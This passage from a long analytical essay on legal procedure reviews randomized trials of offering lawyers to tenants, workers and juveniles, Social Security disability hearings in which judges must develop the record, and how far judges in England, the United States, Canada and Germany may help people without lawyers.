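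A stricter option is to have a neutral person approve the questions in advance. During a dispute over sexual assault hearings at American colleges, one proposal would have required the accused to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones. The closest evidence comes from the intermediaries who reviewed the barristers' lists, but they also did much else, so the effect of the review alone is unclear. Advance approval would also make it harder to follow up an unexpected answer.

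All these reforms risk protecting false testimony as well as true. Henry and colleagues counted it as a success when a child rejected a false suggestion, but a mistaken child who resisted a correct suggestion would mislead the court. When the researchers in the coaching experiment asked neutral questions instead of challenging the children, both the truthful and the lying children mostly kept to their accounts. Calm questioning by an official can therefore fail to expose a false accusation, as happened with children's testimony in the Outreau affair in France.

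Experts need challenging too. Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter (2025), in *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence*, asked 114 potential American jurors how certain they were about an expert's claim to have matched ammunition to a weapon. Experts who expressed more certainty made the jurors more certain. The US National Academy of Sciences and others have criticized this kind of evidence, and a cross-examination that referred to such criticism made the jurors less certain. Re-examination did not restore their certainty, perhaps because the expert's side replied only that courts routinely admit such evidence, which does little to show that the method works. Cross-examination gave the jurors relevant information that the expert's side had no reason to volunteer. But they heard it only because the cross-examiner knew about the criticism, and a less informed or poorly funded lawyer might not.

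## Randomized trials of offering people a lawyer

Experiments with mock cases can show how an advocate influences evidence and verdicts, but not how much a lawyer helps a real person facing eviction or appealing a refusal of benefits. Dozens of studies of American civil cases have tried to measure this by comparing people who had lawyers with people who did not. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) reviewed these studies in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* and judged almost all of them untrustworthy, largely because the two groups also differed in other ways.

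### Selection and the offer effect

A legal aid office that cannot help everyone may take the cases it expects to win, which makes its lawyers look more effective than they are, or the most desperate cases, which makes them look less effective. Someone who keeps phoning until an office agrees to help is probably also good at finding documents and persuading witnesses to come to court. In a juvenile court, a judge may appoint lawyers mainly for the children he is already thinking of locking up. These biases can make lawyers look either more or less effective than they are, so researchers cannot correct for them just by assuming that lawyers matter a little less than the figures suggest.

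A randomized trial avoids the problem by choosing at random who is offered a lawyer. Researchers randomize the offer because they cannot ethically force people to use a lawyer or stop them from finding one. The offer effect is the difference in results between everyone who got the offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they used a lawyer.

Suppose that 200 tenants facing eviction ask a legal aid office for help, and the office offers a lawyer to 100 of them, chosen at random. Each group of 100 contains three kinds of tenant (the figures are invented).

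| Kind of tenant | Number in each group | Wins in the offer group | Wins in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a lawyer with or without the offer | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Uses a lawyer only if offered one | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Never uses a lawyer | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 48 | 36 |

The offer effect is 12 percentage points, or 12 extra wins per 100 tenants offered a lawyer. The offer raised the share of tenants with lawyers from 20% to 80%, so 60 of those 100 tenants used a lawyer because of it. If the offer affects results only by getting people a lawyer, it made no difference to the other 40. All 12 extra wins then came from the 60, and using a lawyer raised their chance of winning by 20 points (12 divided by 0.6).

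Comparing users with non-users overstates the effect. Across both groups, 62 of the 100 tenants with a lawyer won, compared with 22 of the 100 without one. This 40-point gap is twice the true effect, because the tenants who always find a lawyer do unusually well and those who never use one do unusually badly. Greiner and Pattanayak refused to make this comparison, though many readers of their drafts asked for it.

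### Courts where the offer changed the results

In New York's housing courts, by one 1993 estimate, 98% of landlords had lawyers and only 12% of tenants did. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial in the Manhattan court with 268 poor tenants whose landlords were claiming unpaid rent. A paralegal approached tenants as they waited in line at the clerk's office, and a numbered envelope determined whether each tenant would get a volunteer lawyer or return to the same place in line.

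Judgments went against 32% of the tenants offered a lawyer and 52% of the others. The offer also reduced the share who defaulted or failed to appear from 28% to 16%. A judge's questioning could not provide this second benefit, because a judge cannot question someone who is absent.

Only 56% of the offer group got a lawyer, because the program originally planned to give some tenants only advice or a paralegal's help. Seron and colleagues estimated that judgments went against 22% of tenants who used a lawyer, compared with 51% of those who did not. Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in representation rates between the two groups gives a gap of about 38 points instead of 29, so their estimate may be too low.

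Most of the volunteers came from corporate law firms and knew little about housing law, though legal aid specialists guided them closely. The volunteers worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiated time to pay, pursued welfare agencies for missing payments and obtained rent reductions where the landlord had neglected repairs. The court sent all the cases in the study to three judges known for their fairness and their willingness to help tenants without lawyers. Tenants with lawyers still had an advantage before these judges, perhaps because much of the lawyers' work took place outside the courtroom.

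People were assigned to the two groups at random, so their cases were equally strong on average and the merits cannot explain the gap. But the trial does not show which group got the right results. The lawyers may have defeated unjustified claims, justified ones, or some of each.

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, found an even larger effect from offering a lawyer in a Massachusetts District Court, which hears many kinds of cases. The trial covered 129 eviction cases. Nearly all the tenants received a legal aid lawyer's help with the forms for answering the landlord's claim and demanding information. A randomly chosen group was also offered full representation. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In cases that were mainly about money, the group offered representation gained an average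 of 9.4 months' rent in payments and waivers, compared with 1.9 months' for the others.

A lawyer can also matter when there is little to argue about. *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 311 people in Philadelphia who wanted a divorce. Some got access to a volunteer lawyer and the others got minimal help. Three years later, 46% of the first group had ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with 9% of the second. A simple divorce may involve no disputed facts, so much of this difference probably came from knowing how to file the right papers.

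### Courts where it changed little

Unemployment appeals in Massachusetts mix adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Before the hearing, an official contacts the worker and the employer and collects the documents. The hearing officer goes through these documents and questions each witness, and the parties may then ask their own questions.

Greiner and Pattanayak studied 207 workers who phoned the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by supervised law students. The bureau offered to represent 78 of them. Of those who received the offer, 76% won their appeals, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer delayed the decision from an average of about 37 days after the first interview to about 53. For people whose claims the state had wrongly refused, this meant a longer wait for money they probably needed urgently.

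*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy 2012) reports the third trial by Greiner and his colleagues, in a Massachusetts Housing Court, which specializes in evictions. The researchers compared 85 occupants offered full representation with 99 whom the legal aid office referred to a "lawyer for the day", who could help them negotiate on the day of a hearing but could not file motions or speak for them before the judge. Those offered full representation received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, and the others about 1.7. They found no significant difference in whether occupants kept their homes, what the dispute cost them, or any other outcome the researchers measured.

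Almost no case in this court reached the judge until the parties had met with a housing specialist employed by the court. The court called these meetings mediation, but the specialists were unusually forceful for mediators. They investigated the facts, answered questions about the law, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If the parties still disagreed, the judge pressed them to settle. Only 7 of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence.

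In a trial described in *In Defense of Youth* (1972), Stapleton and Teitelbaum randomized offers of a lawyer to children in two American juvenile courts, which they called Zenith and Gotham. The offer reduced the share of children found delinquent from 56% to 40% in Zenith but had no discernible effect in Gotham. They attributed Gotham's result to its informal proceedings and the judges' dominance of them. The judges discouraged lawyers from formally asserting a child's right to stay silent or to confront witnesses.

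Lawyers made little difference to the results in Gotham, apparently because the judges kept them from doing their work, not because the judges did that work themselves. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary of the Massachusetts trial, suggests that forceful housing specialists may similarly have limited what any lawyer could achieve there.

### Does the procedure explain the difference?

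Offering a lawyer made little difference in the three forums where an official took charge of the case, as one would expect if a neutral investigator makes lawyers matter less. But the trials did not randomize the procedure, and they differed in other ways. The table below shows how many people had lawyers in five of the forums and what the effect of the offer implies about the effect of using one.

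| Forum | Had a lawyer (offer group / others) | Result (offer group / others) | Offer effect | Implied effect of using a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Housing Court | 56% / 4% | Judgment against tenant: 32% / 52% | 20 points | About 38 points |
| Zenith juvenile court | 82% / 39% | Found delinquent: 40% / 56% | 16 points | About 37 points |
| Gotham juvenile court | 83% / 11% | No discernible difference | – | – |
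| Massachusetts unemployment appeals | Over 90% / about 39% | Won appeal: 76% / 72% | 5 points | About 9 points, very uncertain |
| Massachusetts Housing Court | About 83% / 7% (full representation) | No significant difference | – | – |

One rival explanation is that people who did not get the offer found help elsewhere. About 39% did in the unemployment trial, which would hide part of the benefit of having a lawyer. But the figure was the same in Zenith, where the offer still had a large effect. In Gotham, only 11% of the children without an offer had a lawyer, so the gap in representation between the groups was larger than in Zenith, yet the offer had no effect.

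Outside help better explains the Housing Court result. Among occupants without the offer whose cases went to court, about 56% used a lawyer for the day. Many had also attended a clinic where legal aid staff helped them fill in the forms. The trial therefore compared a lot of help with a little, and did not measure how people with no help would have done. But almost everyone in the District Court trial had help with the same kinds of forms, and full representation still made a large difference.

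The people in the trials may also have had different kinds of cases. In the unemployment trial, workers who appealed without an offer from the bureau won 65% of the time, compared with 47% of all workers who appealed in Massachusetts. People persistent enough to phone the bureau may have been unusually capable or had unusually strong cases. Greiner and Pattanayak suspected that this explained much of their result, though they thought the active hearing officers and the relatively simple issues might also have contributed. If they were right, the same students might have made a larger difference for people who would never have phoned.

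The two eviction trials differed in a similar way. In slides comparing them, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy note that the legal aid office in the District Court trial contacted people individually and screened their cases, while the Housing Court office waited for people to call and did not screen aggressively. The lawyers' style also differed, and in the District Court it was "aggressive, confrontational, scary". Either difference could have produced a larger effect in the District Court trial, even if the court's procedure played no part.

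Small sample size is a particular problem in the unemployment trial. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of an offer ran from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16, or to a gain of 9 after statistical adjustment. The interval for the effect of actually using a representative ran from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which Greiner and Pattanayak considered too wide to be useful. An active hearing officer may have made lawyers nearly irrelevant, but these results are also compatible with a lawyer raising a worker's chances by 20 points.

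In the Housing Court trial, chance alone could shift a difference in percentages by roughly 15 points in either direction. The trial could therefore have missed a modest effect, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the one in the District Court trial. The difference between the two eviction trials is probably real, though its cause is unclear.

Together, the trials give modest support to the idea that active officials reduce the effect of unequal advocacy. The Gotham result is hard to explain by outside help, but it also reflects worst on the officials. A direct test would randomize the procedure as well as the offer of a lawyer, which none of these trials did.

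### Knowing the procedure and arguing the law

*Elements of Professional Expertise* (Sandefur 2015) combined earlier studies of civil cases and calculated the range of effects lawyers could have under different assumptions about which cases get lawyers. Knowledge of the law that governs a dispute explained surprisingly little of the advantage that people with lawyers had over people without them. Lawyers made the most difference where they guided clients through procedures that were simple for a lawyer, and where their presence helped make a court follow its own rules.

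The trials are consistent with Sandefur's finding that lawyers help mainly through their knowledge of procedure. The volunteers in Manhattan were not experts in housing law, and much of their work was arithmetic, paperwork and negotiation. If the finding is right, simpler forms or an official with a duty to develop the record could replace part of what a lawyer does. But Sandefur's synthesis relies mostly on non-randomized studies of the kind Greiner and Pattanayak distrust. Her calculations show how much selection could affect the results, but they cannot remove that bias. Her finding also compares having a lawyer with having none, and legal argument may matter more when both sides have lawyers who know the procedure.

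### Offering everyone a lawyer

A trial with a few hundred people cannot show what happens when every poor tenant has a lawyer. New York City has moved toward this by gradually extending free representation in housing court to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty guideline. In *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, Cassidy and Currie (2022) treated the rollout as a natural experiment, since it gave some tenants lawyers before others without a researcher's lottery. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to face a judgment giving the landlord possession and faced smaller money judgments. This agrees with the trial by Seron and colleagues a quarter-century earlier.

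But landlords may raise rents when eviction becomes slower and less certain. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that the program raised advertised rents by $22 to $38 a month within two years. Tenants who never go to court therefore bear part of the cost of equalizing the parties. A small trial would miss this effect, because landlords have no reason to change their rents when only a few randomly chosen tenants get lawyers. Landlords might also raise rents if an official protected tenants equally well, so the cost is not necessarily specific to lawyers.

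### Differences between lawyers

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) measured how the type of defense lawyer affected the outcomes of murder cases in Philadelphia. The city assigned one in five poor defendants to its public defenders, effectively at random, and the court appointed private lawyers for the rest. Compared with the appointed lawyers, the public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

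Anderson and Heaton also analyzed their cases with the methods of earlier, non-randomized studies and got much smaller estimates. Selection bias can therefore make a lawyer's effect look smaller as well as larger than it is.

Smaller differences appear even between colleagues. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) used the random assignment of felony cases within the Las Vegas public defender's office to compare its lawyers. On average, clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience received prison terms 17% shorter than clients of a first-year lawyer did. The lawyer's law school and gender made no significant difference.

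These two studies come closer than the trials to measuring persuadability, because every defendant had a lawyer and chance decided which one. They come from American criminal courts, where the parties have process control, and nobody has measured the same gap in comparable French or German cases. The Philadelphia result also depends on more than courtroom skill. The judges and lawyers Anderson and Heaton interviewed said the appointed lawyers were poorly paid, worked largely alone and relied on judges for future appointments, all of which discouraged thorough preparation. The public defenders worked in teams and had their own investigators. Better pay and investigators for the appointed lawyers might therefore narrow the gap without changing who questions the witnesses.

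## Agency hearings where the judge must develop the record

The randomized trial of unemployment appeals was too small to show whether an active official can make up for a missing lawyer. The US Social Security Administration relies on active officials on a far larger scale. Its disability programs pay about $200 billion a year to about 16 million people, according to *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

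A state official first decides each claim from the medical and work records. These officials approved about a third of claims in fiscal 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Examining Changes to Social Security's Disability Appeals Process*. Claimants who are refused can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency. They may bring a lawyer or another representative. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand calculate in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (2023) that 82% did so between 2007 and 2014.

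No one appears for the government. The judge must develop the record by seeking out relevant evidence even when no party offers it, look into both sides, and then decide, although the claimant still has the burden of proof. When the claimant has a representative, the hearing therefore resembles the mixed pair in the 1973 experiment by Lind and colleagues, in which the facts leaned toward the side with the partisan lawyer. In the 1980s the agency tried sending its own representatives to some hearings, but a federal court stopped the project.

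### Three Supreme Court cases

In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court considered the disability claim of Perales, a San Antonio truck driver who hurt his back lifting something at work. A surgeon operated but found no damaged disc. Perales's own doctor, who had seen him more than 30 times, testified that he was permanently disabled. The agency had paid three other specialists to examine him, and one of them reported that he was deliberately exaggerating. A neutral medical adviser, who had not examined him, testified that the reports showed a mild back problem. The hearing examiner, as these judges were then called, rejected the claim.

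Perales objected that he could not cross-examine the doctors who wrote the reports. He also argued that an official who had to build the government's case would naturally favor the evidence he had gathered. The Court rejected both arguments. Perales's lawyer could have requested subpoenas for the doctors but had not, and the examiner's role was to develop the facts, not to act as the government's lawyer. The government's lawyer had said the same at oral argument.

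The Court cited the examiners' reversal of 44.2% of the refusals they heard as evidence of fairness. This rate shows that they did not simply support the agency, but not that their decisions were right. Three justices dissented because they thought cross-examining the doctors was essential. The majority noted that Perales had more medical examinations than most people could afford, but those examinations defeated his claim, and he depended on his lawyer to challenge them.

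If the judge is responsible for finding the issues, a claimant should arguably not lose a good point because nobody raised it. The Supreme Court considered this argument in *Sims v. Apfel* (2000). Juatassa Sims told a federal court that the agency judge should have ordered a medical examination and had asked a job expert questions that left out some of her ailments. Her lawyer had not made these complaints in her appeal within the agency, so the lower court refused to consider them.

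The Supreme Court ruled for Sims by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority described the proceedings as inquisitorial and wrote that the judge must develop the arguments for and against benefits. The fifth, Justice O'Connor, relied only on the agency's failure to warn claimants that they had to raise every issue, so the broad description of the judge's duty lacked a majority. The dissenters agreed that the proceedings were not adversarial, but saw no reason to excuse the omissions of a lawyer who had filed 19 pages of other arguments.

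*Sims* concerned the appeal that follows the hearing. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Supreme Court also excused claimants who had failed to raise an issue at the hearing itself. The claimants objected that the agency had appointed its judges unconstitutionally, a problem those judges could not have fixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Carr v. Saul* (2021) cites a footnote in which the Court suggested that routine objections to a refusal of benefits might be treated differently. A claimant whose lawyer forgets to ask for an X-ray may therefore still lose that point. Dubin, in *Why Carr v. Saul Should Signal the End of Common Law Issue Exhaustion*, argues that courts should stop imposing this kind of rule in inquisitorial proceedings.

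Judges have a stronger duty to develop the record when a claimant has no representative. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires them to explore all the relevant facts "scrupulously and conscientiously" in such cases. A claimant with a poor lawyer may therefore be entitled to less help from the judge than one who has no lawyer.

When a court finds that a judge breached the duty to develop the record, it usually sends the case back for another hearing instead of awarding benefits. In the Fifth Circuit case, the government itself asked for the case to be sent back so the agency could look further into a man's hearing loss. Claimants generally have to show that the missing evidence might have changed the result, which is difficult for someone who does not know what evidence exists.

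### A back injury with almost no records

Suppose that a 52-year-old warehouse worker says she can no longer work because of a back injury. She finished high school, has done only unskilled work and has no representative. Her file contains two short notes from a free clinic that mention back pain, and no scans. (The case is invented.)

The claimant's own account is not enough, because the rules require medical evidence of a physical or mental condition. The judge should ask the clinic for her complete records, follow up if it does not reply, and ask her doctor there what she can still do. If that leaves the question open, he should order an examination at the government's expense, perhaps with an X-ray.

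At the hearing, the judge should explain to the claimant that she can have a representative, that many charge only if they win, and that some are free. If she continues alone, he should ask how long she can sit and stand, how much she can lift, and what her old job involved. Before holding her lack of treatment against her, he should ask why she didn't get any, since she may not have been able to afford it. He should also show her the examining doctor's report and explain that she can dispute it or ask for a subpoena.

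The judge will probably also question a vocational expert, by describing a person with certain limitations and asking what jobs that person could do. If the judge leaves out one of the worker's limitations, the answer will not apply to her. One of Sims's complaints was that the judge in her case had done this.

Back pain rarely matches the agency's list of conditions that qualify automatically, so the judge must usually decide whether she can do her old job or any other. Suppose she cannot do her old job. Under the agency's rules, someone of her age, education and work history counts as disabled if she can do only seated work, but not if she can do light work, which usually means being on her feet for about six hours a day. A representative who knew this would ask the clinic's doctor exactly how long she can stand. A conscientious judge would ask too, but has less reason to keep pressing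 for an answer.

### Does the duty replace an advocate?

GAO found that judges awarded benefits to claimants with representatives nearly three times as often as to claimants without them. This difference does not measure how much the representatives helped, because they have a reason to choose strong cases. They usually receive a quarter of the client's overdue benefits, up to a limit, and nothing if the client loses.

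Hoynes and colleagues tried to remove this bias in a study of 7.4 million applications from 2010 to 2014, looking at representation during the state official's first decision, before any hearing. Judges had been approving fewer claims, which reduced law firms' income, and some firms apparently responded by taking on clients earlier. New applicants were more likely to have a representative in places and months where these firms handled a larger share of hearings. Hoynes and colleagues used this variation, which should have little to do with the strength of an applicant's claim, to estimate the effect of representation.

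| Outcome | Difference in an ordinary comparison | Estimated effect of early representation |
|---|---|---|
| Award at the first decision | +0.7 points | +23 points |
| Appeal to a hearing | +27 points | −45 points |
| Award in the end, including after appeals | +4.6 points | No detectable change |
| Total time | +17 days | −316 days |

The ordinary comparison adjusts for age, diagnosis and other recorded differences, but it is still misleading. Claimants who had representatives early were more likely to have conditions for which state officials seldom approve claims, such as back problems, and their claims probably also differed in ways the data did not record.

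The second column applies to the roughly 10% of applicants whose use of a representative depended on the local market. Without a representative, about 14.5% of them would have received an award at the first decision. Nearly all the additional early awards from having a representative went to people whose conditions were on the automatic list. State officials are supposed to check that list and request missing medical records, yet representatives apparently won awards that these officials would otherwise have refused. This is evidence that an official's inquiry did not replace an advocate. The benefit was largest for mental illness and small for back pain, so early help might have made little difference to the warehouse worker.

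The unchanged rate of final awards might suggest that hearings correct the state officials' mistakes. Much of the credit for this may belong to representatives rather than judges, because most claimants have a representative by the time they reach a hearing. The estimates are also fairly uncertain. When Hoynes and colleagues measured the firms' market share in a simpler way, the estimated effects on early awards and total time were smaller and less precise.

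### Differences between judges

Even if the duty to develop the record made the advocate less important, the result could still depend on which judge investigated. GAO estimated that a typical claim's chance of an award could be as much as 46 percentage points higher with a judge at the 95th percentile of leniency than with one at the 5th. Most pairs of judges differ by less.

GAO adjusted for factors including the claimant's age and condition and the hearing office, so these do not explain the gap. But the estimate does not show which judges were right, or whether they investigated differently or weighed similar evidence differently. Judges in adversarial courts also differ from one another, and GAO did not compare the two procedures.

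The gap between judges narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, which officials attributed to training and quality checks. According to Hoynes and colleagues, the agency's efforts to make judges more consistent also helped reduce the share of hearings that ended in an award, from 79% in 2008 to 55% in 2017. Central supervision can therefore make neutral investigators more consistent, but it also gives the agency power over a very large number of claims.

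A judge can also abuse this power. GAO mentions a retired judge who went to prison for a scheme with a lawyer to obtain benefits fraudulently for thousands of claimants. The scheme was probably easier because no government lawyer was at the hearings to object.

### Caseload

In fiscal 2016, the agency had about 1,500 judges and issued more than 637,000 hearing decisions and dismissals, or about 425 per judge. A judge working 2,000 hours a year would have less than five hours per case to read the file, hold the hearing and decide. In 2007, the agency had asked judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, which would leave three or four hours for each. However, staff help to collect records and draft decisions, and some cases end without a hearing.

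A judge with so little time has a reason to accept a thin file rather than order another examination or hold a second hearing, and his written decision may not show that he missed something. Dewatripont and Tirole described this problem of unobservable effort, and a shortage of time makes it worse. The justices in *Perales* were already worried about workload in 1971, when there were just over 20,000 disability hearings a year. They gave the cost of bringing doctors to hearings as one reason for accepting written reports.

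GAO found no relationship between a hearing office's backlog and its award rate. This is only mildly reassuring, because rushed judges could wrongly approve some claims and wrongly deny others without changing the overall rate. In 2016 the agency cut back two of its five kinds of quality review so that staff could help decide claims faster.

### Veterans, British tribunals and German social courts

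The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a broader duty to assist. It must help veterans obtain evidence, including a medical examination if the claim requires one. It must also give them the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is evenly balanced.

In *Walters v. National Association of Radiation Survivors* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred veterans from paying a lawyer more than $10 to handle a claim. The Court cited figures from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where veterans won 18.3% of appeals with a lawyer, about 16% to 17% with other representatives, and 15.2% alone. The gap is small, but lawyers handled only about 2% of the appeals, and those willing to work for $10 were not typical. Most veterans had free help from veterans' organizations. The figures therefore don't measure what an ordinary paid lawyer would have achieved. Congress has since relaxed the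 limit.

British research found a larger gap. *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn, 1989) estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a social security appeal from 30% to 48%, even though these tribunals were supposed to be informal enough for people to manage alone. *Tribunals Ain't What They Used to Be* (Michael Adler, 2009) found a much smaller gap. Adler thought this was because tribunals had become more active in helping people present their cases. This is plausible, but neither study assigned representatives at random, and advice before the hearing may also have helped people who then appeared alone.

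German social courts, which hear disputes about pensions, disability and other benefits, must investigate the facts themselves, unlike German civil courts. The agency that refused the benefit is a party to the case, so the judge does not have to defend its decision. Claimants pay no court fees and need a lawyer only in the highest social court. They can challenge the court's own expert by insisting that the court hear a doctor of their choice, but it may make them pay in advance, which makes this option easier to use for claimants with money.

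### Faster records and AI in 2026

Faster access to medical records could give judges more time to investigate. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an official who said the agency could obtain complete, structured medical records within seconds or minutes. This would help most when a claimant has seen many doctors, but it would do little for the warehouse worker, who still needs an examination.

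Software can also search the records. In the early 2020s, Social Security introduced an AI tool called IMAGEN to help staff find relevant evidence in medical files. VA officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some employees had reported incorrect information from the VA's claims technology. Such errors are especially dangerous for claimants without representatives, because if a busy official relies on the software, there may be no one else to check its results against the original records.

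## How far a trial judge may help people without lawyers

Social Security judges must develop the record, but trial judges in ordinary common-law courts usually have no such duty. American courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and three-quarters of these involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Engstrom and Engstrom, in *We should focus on—and invest in—AI that serves people without lawyers*, add that most of these cases pit an institution with a lawyer, such as a landlord, bank or debt collector, against an individual without one.

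Suppose a company buys old credit card debts and sues a man for $3,000. He thinks he paid some of it years ago. He does not know that the debt may be too old to enforce, or that the company must prove it bought the debt. If the judge says nothing, he will probably lose even if the law is on his side. If she tells him the debt may be too old, she gives him a complete defence, and the company's lawyer may reasonably ask whether she is still neutral.

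### Five kinds of help

The mildest thing the judge could do is explain the procedure, including who speaks first and what the company has to prove. She could also ask neutral questions, such as when he last made a payment. Going further, she could tell him what his case is missing, such as a bank statement showing that he paid. She could raise a defence he has not thought of, such as the age of the debt. Finally, she could obtain evidence herself by ordering the original bank to send its records.

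The table gives a simplified picture of where civil courts in four countries draw the line. Small claims and family courts often allow more.

| Kind of help | England | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining procedure | Allowed | Allowed, and encouraged in some states | Encouraged | Required where needed |
| Asking neutral questions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Required where needed |
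| Naming a missing element | Some room | Up to the judge | Allowed, as information about the law | Required, for both sides |
| Raising an unpleaded defence | Generally not | Disputed | Unsettled | Not the age of the claim |
| Calling evidence | Not witnesses | Often allowed, seldom done | Normally not witnesses | Experts and documents, but only witnesses a party has named |

### England: limits on intervention and on indulgence

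In *Jones v National Coal Board* (1957), Lord Denning set out the Court of Appeal's rule that a judge may not call a witness in a civil dispute. A roof fall had killed a miner, and his widow sued his employer. The trial judge took over much of the questioning of the employer's witnesses and kept interrupting the cross-examination by the widow's barrister. Both sides complained. The Court of Appeal accepted that the judge was trying to understand the technical evidence, protect the witnesses and save time. It still ordered a new trial, because his interruptions gave witnesses time to think and may have kept her barrister from getting useful answers.

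Both sides in *Jones* had barristers who could have asked the questions. The court's reasoning is weaker when one party has nobody to ask them. Since 2015, England's Civil Procedure Rules have allowed a judge to find out from an unrepresented party what a witness ought to be asked, and then to put the questions herself.

*Bullying, Threatening and Animus* (Martin, 2020) explains that *Jones* is still the leading authority on unfair trials. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz and others* (2020), a man sued a newspaper for libel over an article that accused him, among other things, of making fraudulent profits at a café. He represented himself, in a language that was not his first. The judge subjected him to what the UK Supreme Court called a "barrage of hostility". The Supreme Court ordered a full retrial and said that judges must moderate their behavior toward people without lawyers, who probably cannot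 withstand pressure from the bench.

In *Jones* the judge hindered both sides, and in *Serafin* he harassed the party without a lawyer. Neither judge went wrong by helping the weaker party too much, so the cases offer little guidance on how far a judge may go to bring out a point that a litigant would otherwise miss. A cautious judge may still take them as a reason to say as little as possible, since a silent judge is unlikely to face this kind of appeal.

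The UK Supreme Court's *Barton v Wright Hassall LLP* (2018) limits how far courts will excuse a litigant's mistakes. Mark Barton was suing his former solicitors without a lawyer. The day before his claim form expired, he emailed it to their lawyers. The rules allowed service by email only if the lawyers had agreed to it, and they had not. They told him so ten days later, when it was too late to start a new claim.

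By three votes to two, the Supreme Court refused to treat Barton's emailed claim as validly served. Lord Sumption thought it reasonable to expect a litigant to learn any rule that is not especially obscure. The Law Gazette reports his view that judges can make allowances in how they run hearings, but should not usually hold people without lawyers to a lower standard of compliance with the rules. The opposing lawyers had no duty to warn Barton of his mistake. The dissenters replied that his email had achieved all the purposes of formal service, and that letting the solicitors escape the claim would give them a windfall.

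A competent lawyer would have checked the rule on email. Barton made his mistake before any judge had heard from him on the matter, so no trial judge, however helpful, could have prevented it.

### The United States and Canada: safeguards in place of a lawyer

In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a father whom a South Carolina court had jailed for twelve months for being nearly $6,000 behind on child support. Neither he nor the mother had a lawyer, and the judge made no finding on whether he could pay. The federal judge Bibas (2025) points out in *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI* that all nine justices rejected the argument that the father had a right to a free lawyer.

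But five justices held that jailing the father was unlawful because the court had provided no adequate substitute for a lawyer. They suggested telling the parent that his ability to pay is the crucial issue, giving him a form to describe his finances, letting him answer neutral questions about them, and making an express finding on whether he can pay. The majority also worried that giving only the father a lawyer could make the hearing less fair to the mother. It did not decide what should happen when the parent owes the money to the government, which is likely to have a lawyer.

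In *Pintea v. Johns* (2017), a judgment only a few paragraphs long, the Supreme Court of Canada endorsed the Canadian Judicial Council's 2006 principles on self-represented people. Under these principles, a judge may explain the process, give information about the law and the evidence needed, change the order in which the parties give evidence, and question witnesses. Valentin Pintea was suing over a car accident without a lawyer. After he moved house without giving the court his new address and missed several meetings about the case, a judge held him in contempt and struck out his claim. The Supreme Court restored it because the other side had not proved that he knew about the orders to attend.

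Pintea got his claim back under the ordinary law of contempt, which requires proof that the person knew of the order. Barton did not get his back, but this difference does not by itself show that Canada is more forgiving than England. The principles are advisory, so they leave judges a good deal of choice.

American ethics rules leave even more to the judge's discretion. Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues reviewed the rules of every state and the District of Columbia in *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (2022). They found that 29 expressly allow judges to make reasonable accommodations for people without lawyers, another 11 go further and encourage particular kinds of help, and 11 do not mention the subject. None requires judges to help. In official guidance, California encourages judges to ask questions, while Montana tells them to intervene as little as possible.

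### Germany: a duty to both sides

Section 139 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to give much of this help. The judge must discuss the facts and the law with the parties as far as necessary, ask questions, and try to get them to complete their allegations, name their evidence and make the right requests. She may not base her decision on a point that a party has clearly overlooked unless she has raised it and given both sides a chance to respond. She must give these hints as early as possible and note them in the file, so that an appeal court can check whether she gave them.

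In the debt case, a German judge would have to ask the man how he intends to prove that he paid. She could not suggest that the debt is too old to enforce, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2003 that a party can challenge a judge for bias if she points out this defence to the other side. The code lets her order an expert report or a document herself, though Bohlander's warning about the Mercedes claim suggests that a judge who looks for evidence takes a risk.

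The duty applies to both sides, with or without lawyers, so it does not always help the weaker party. If the company forgot to prove that it had bought the debt, a passive judge might dismiss the claim, but a judge with this duty would have to point out the omission, and the company could then file the contract.

### What judges do in courts with few lawyers

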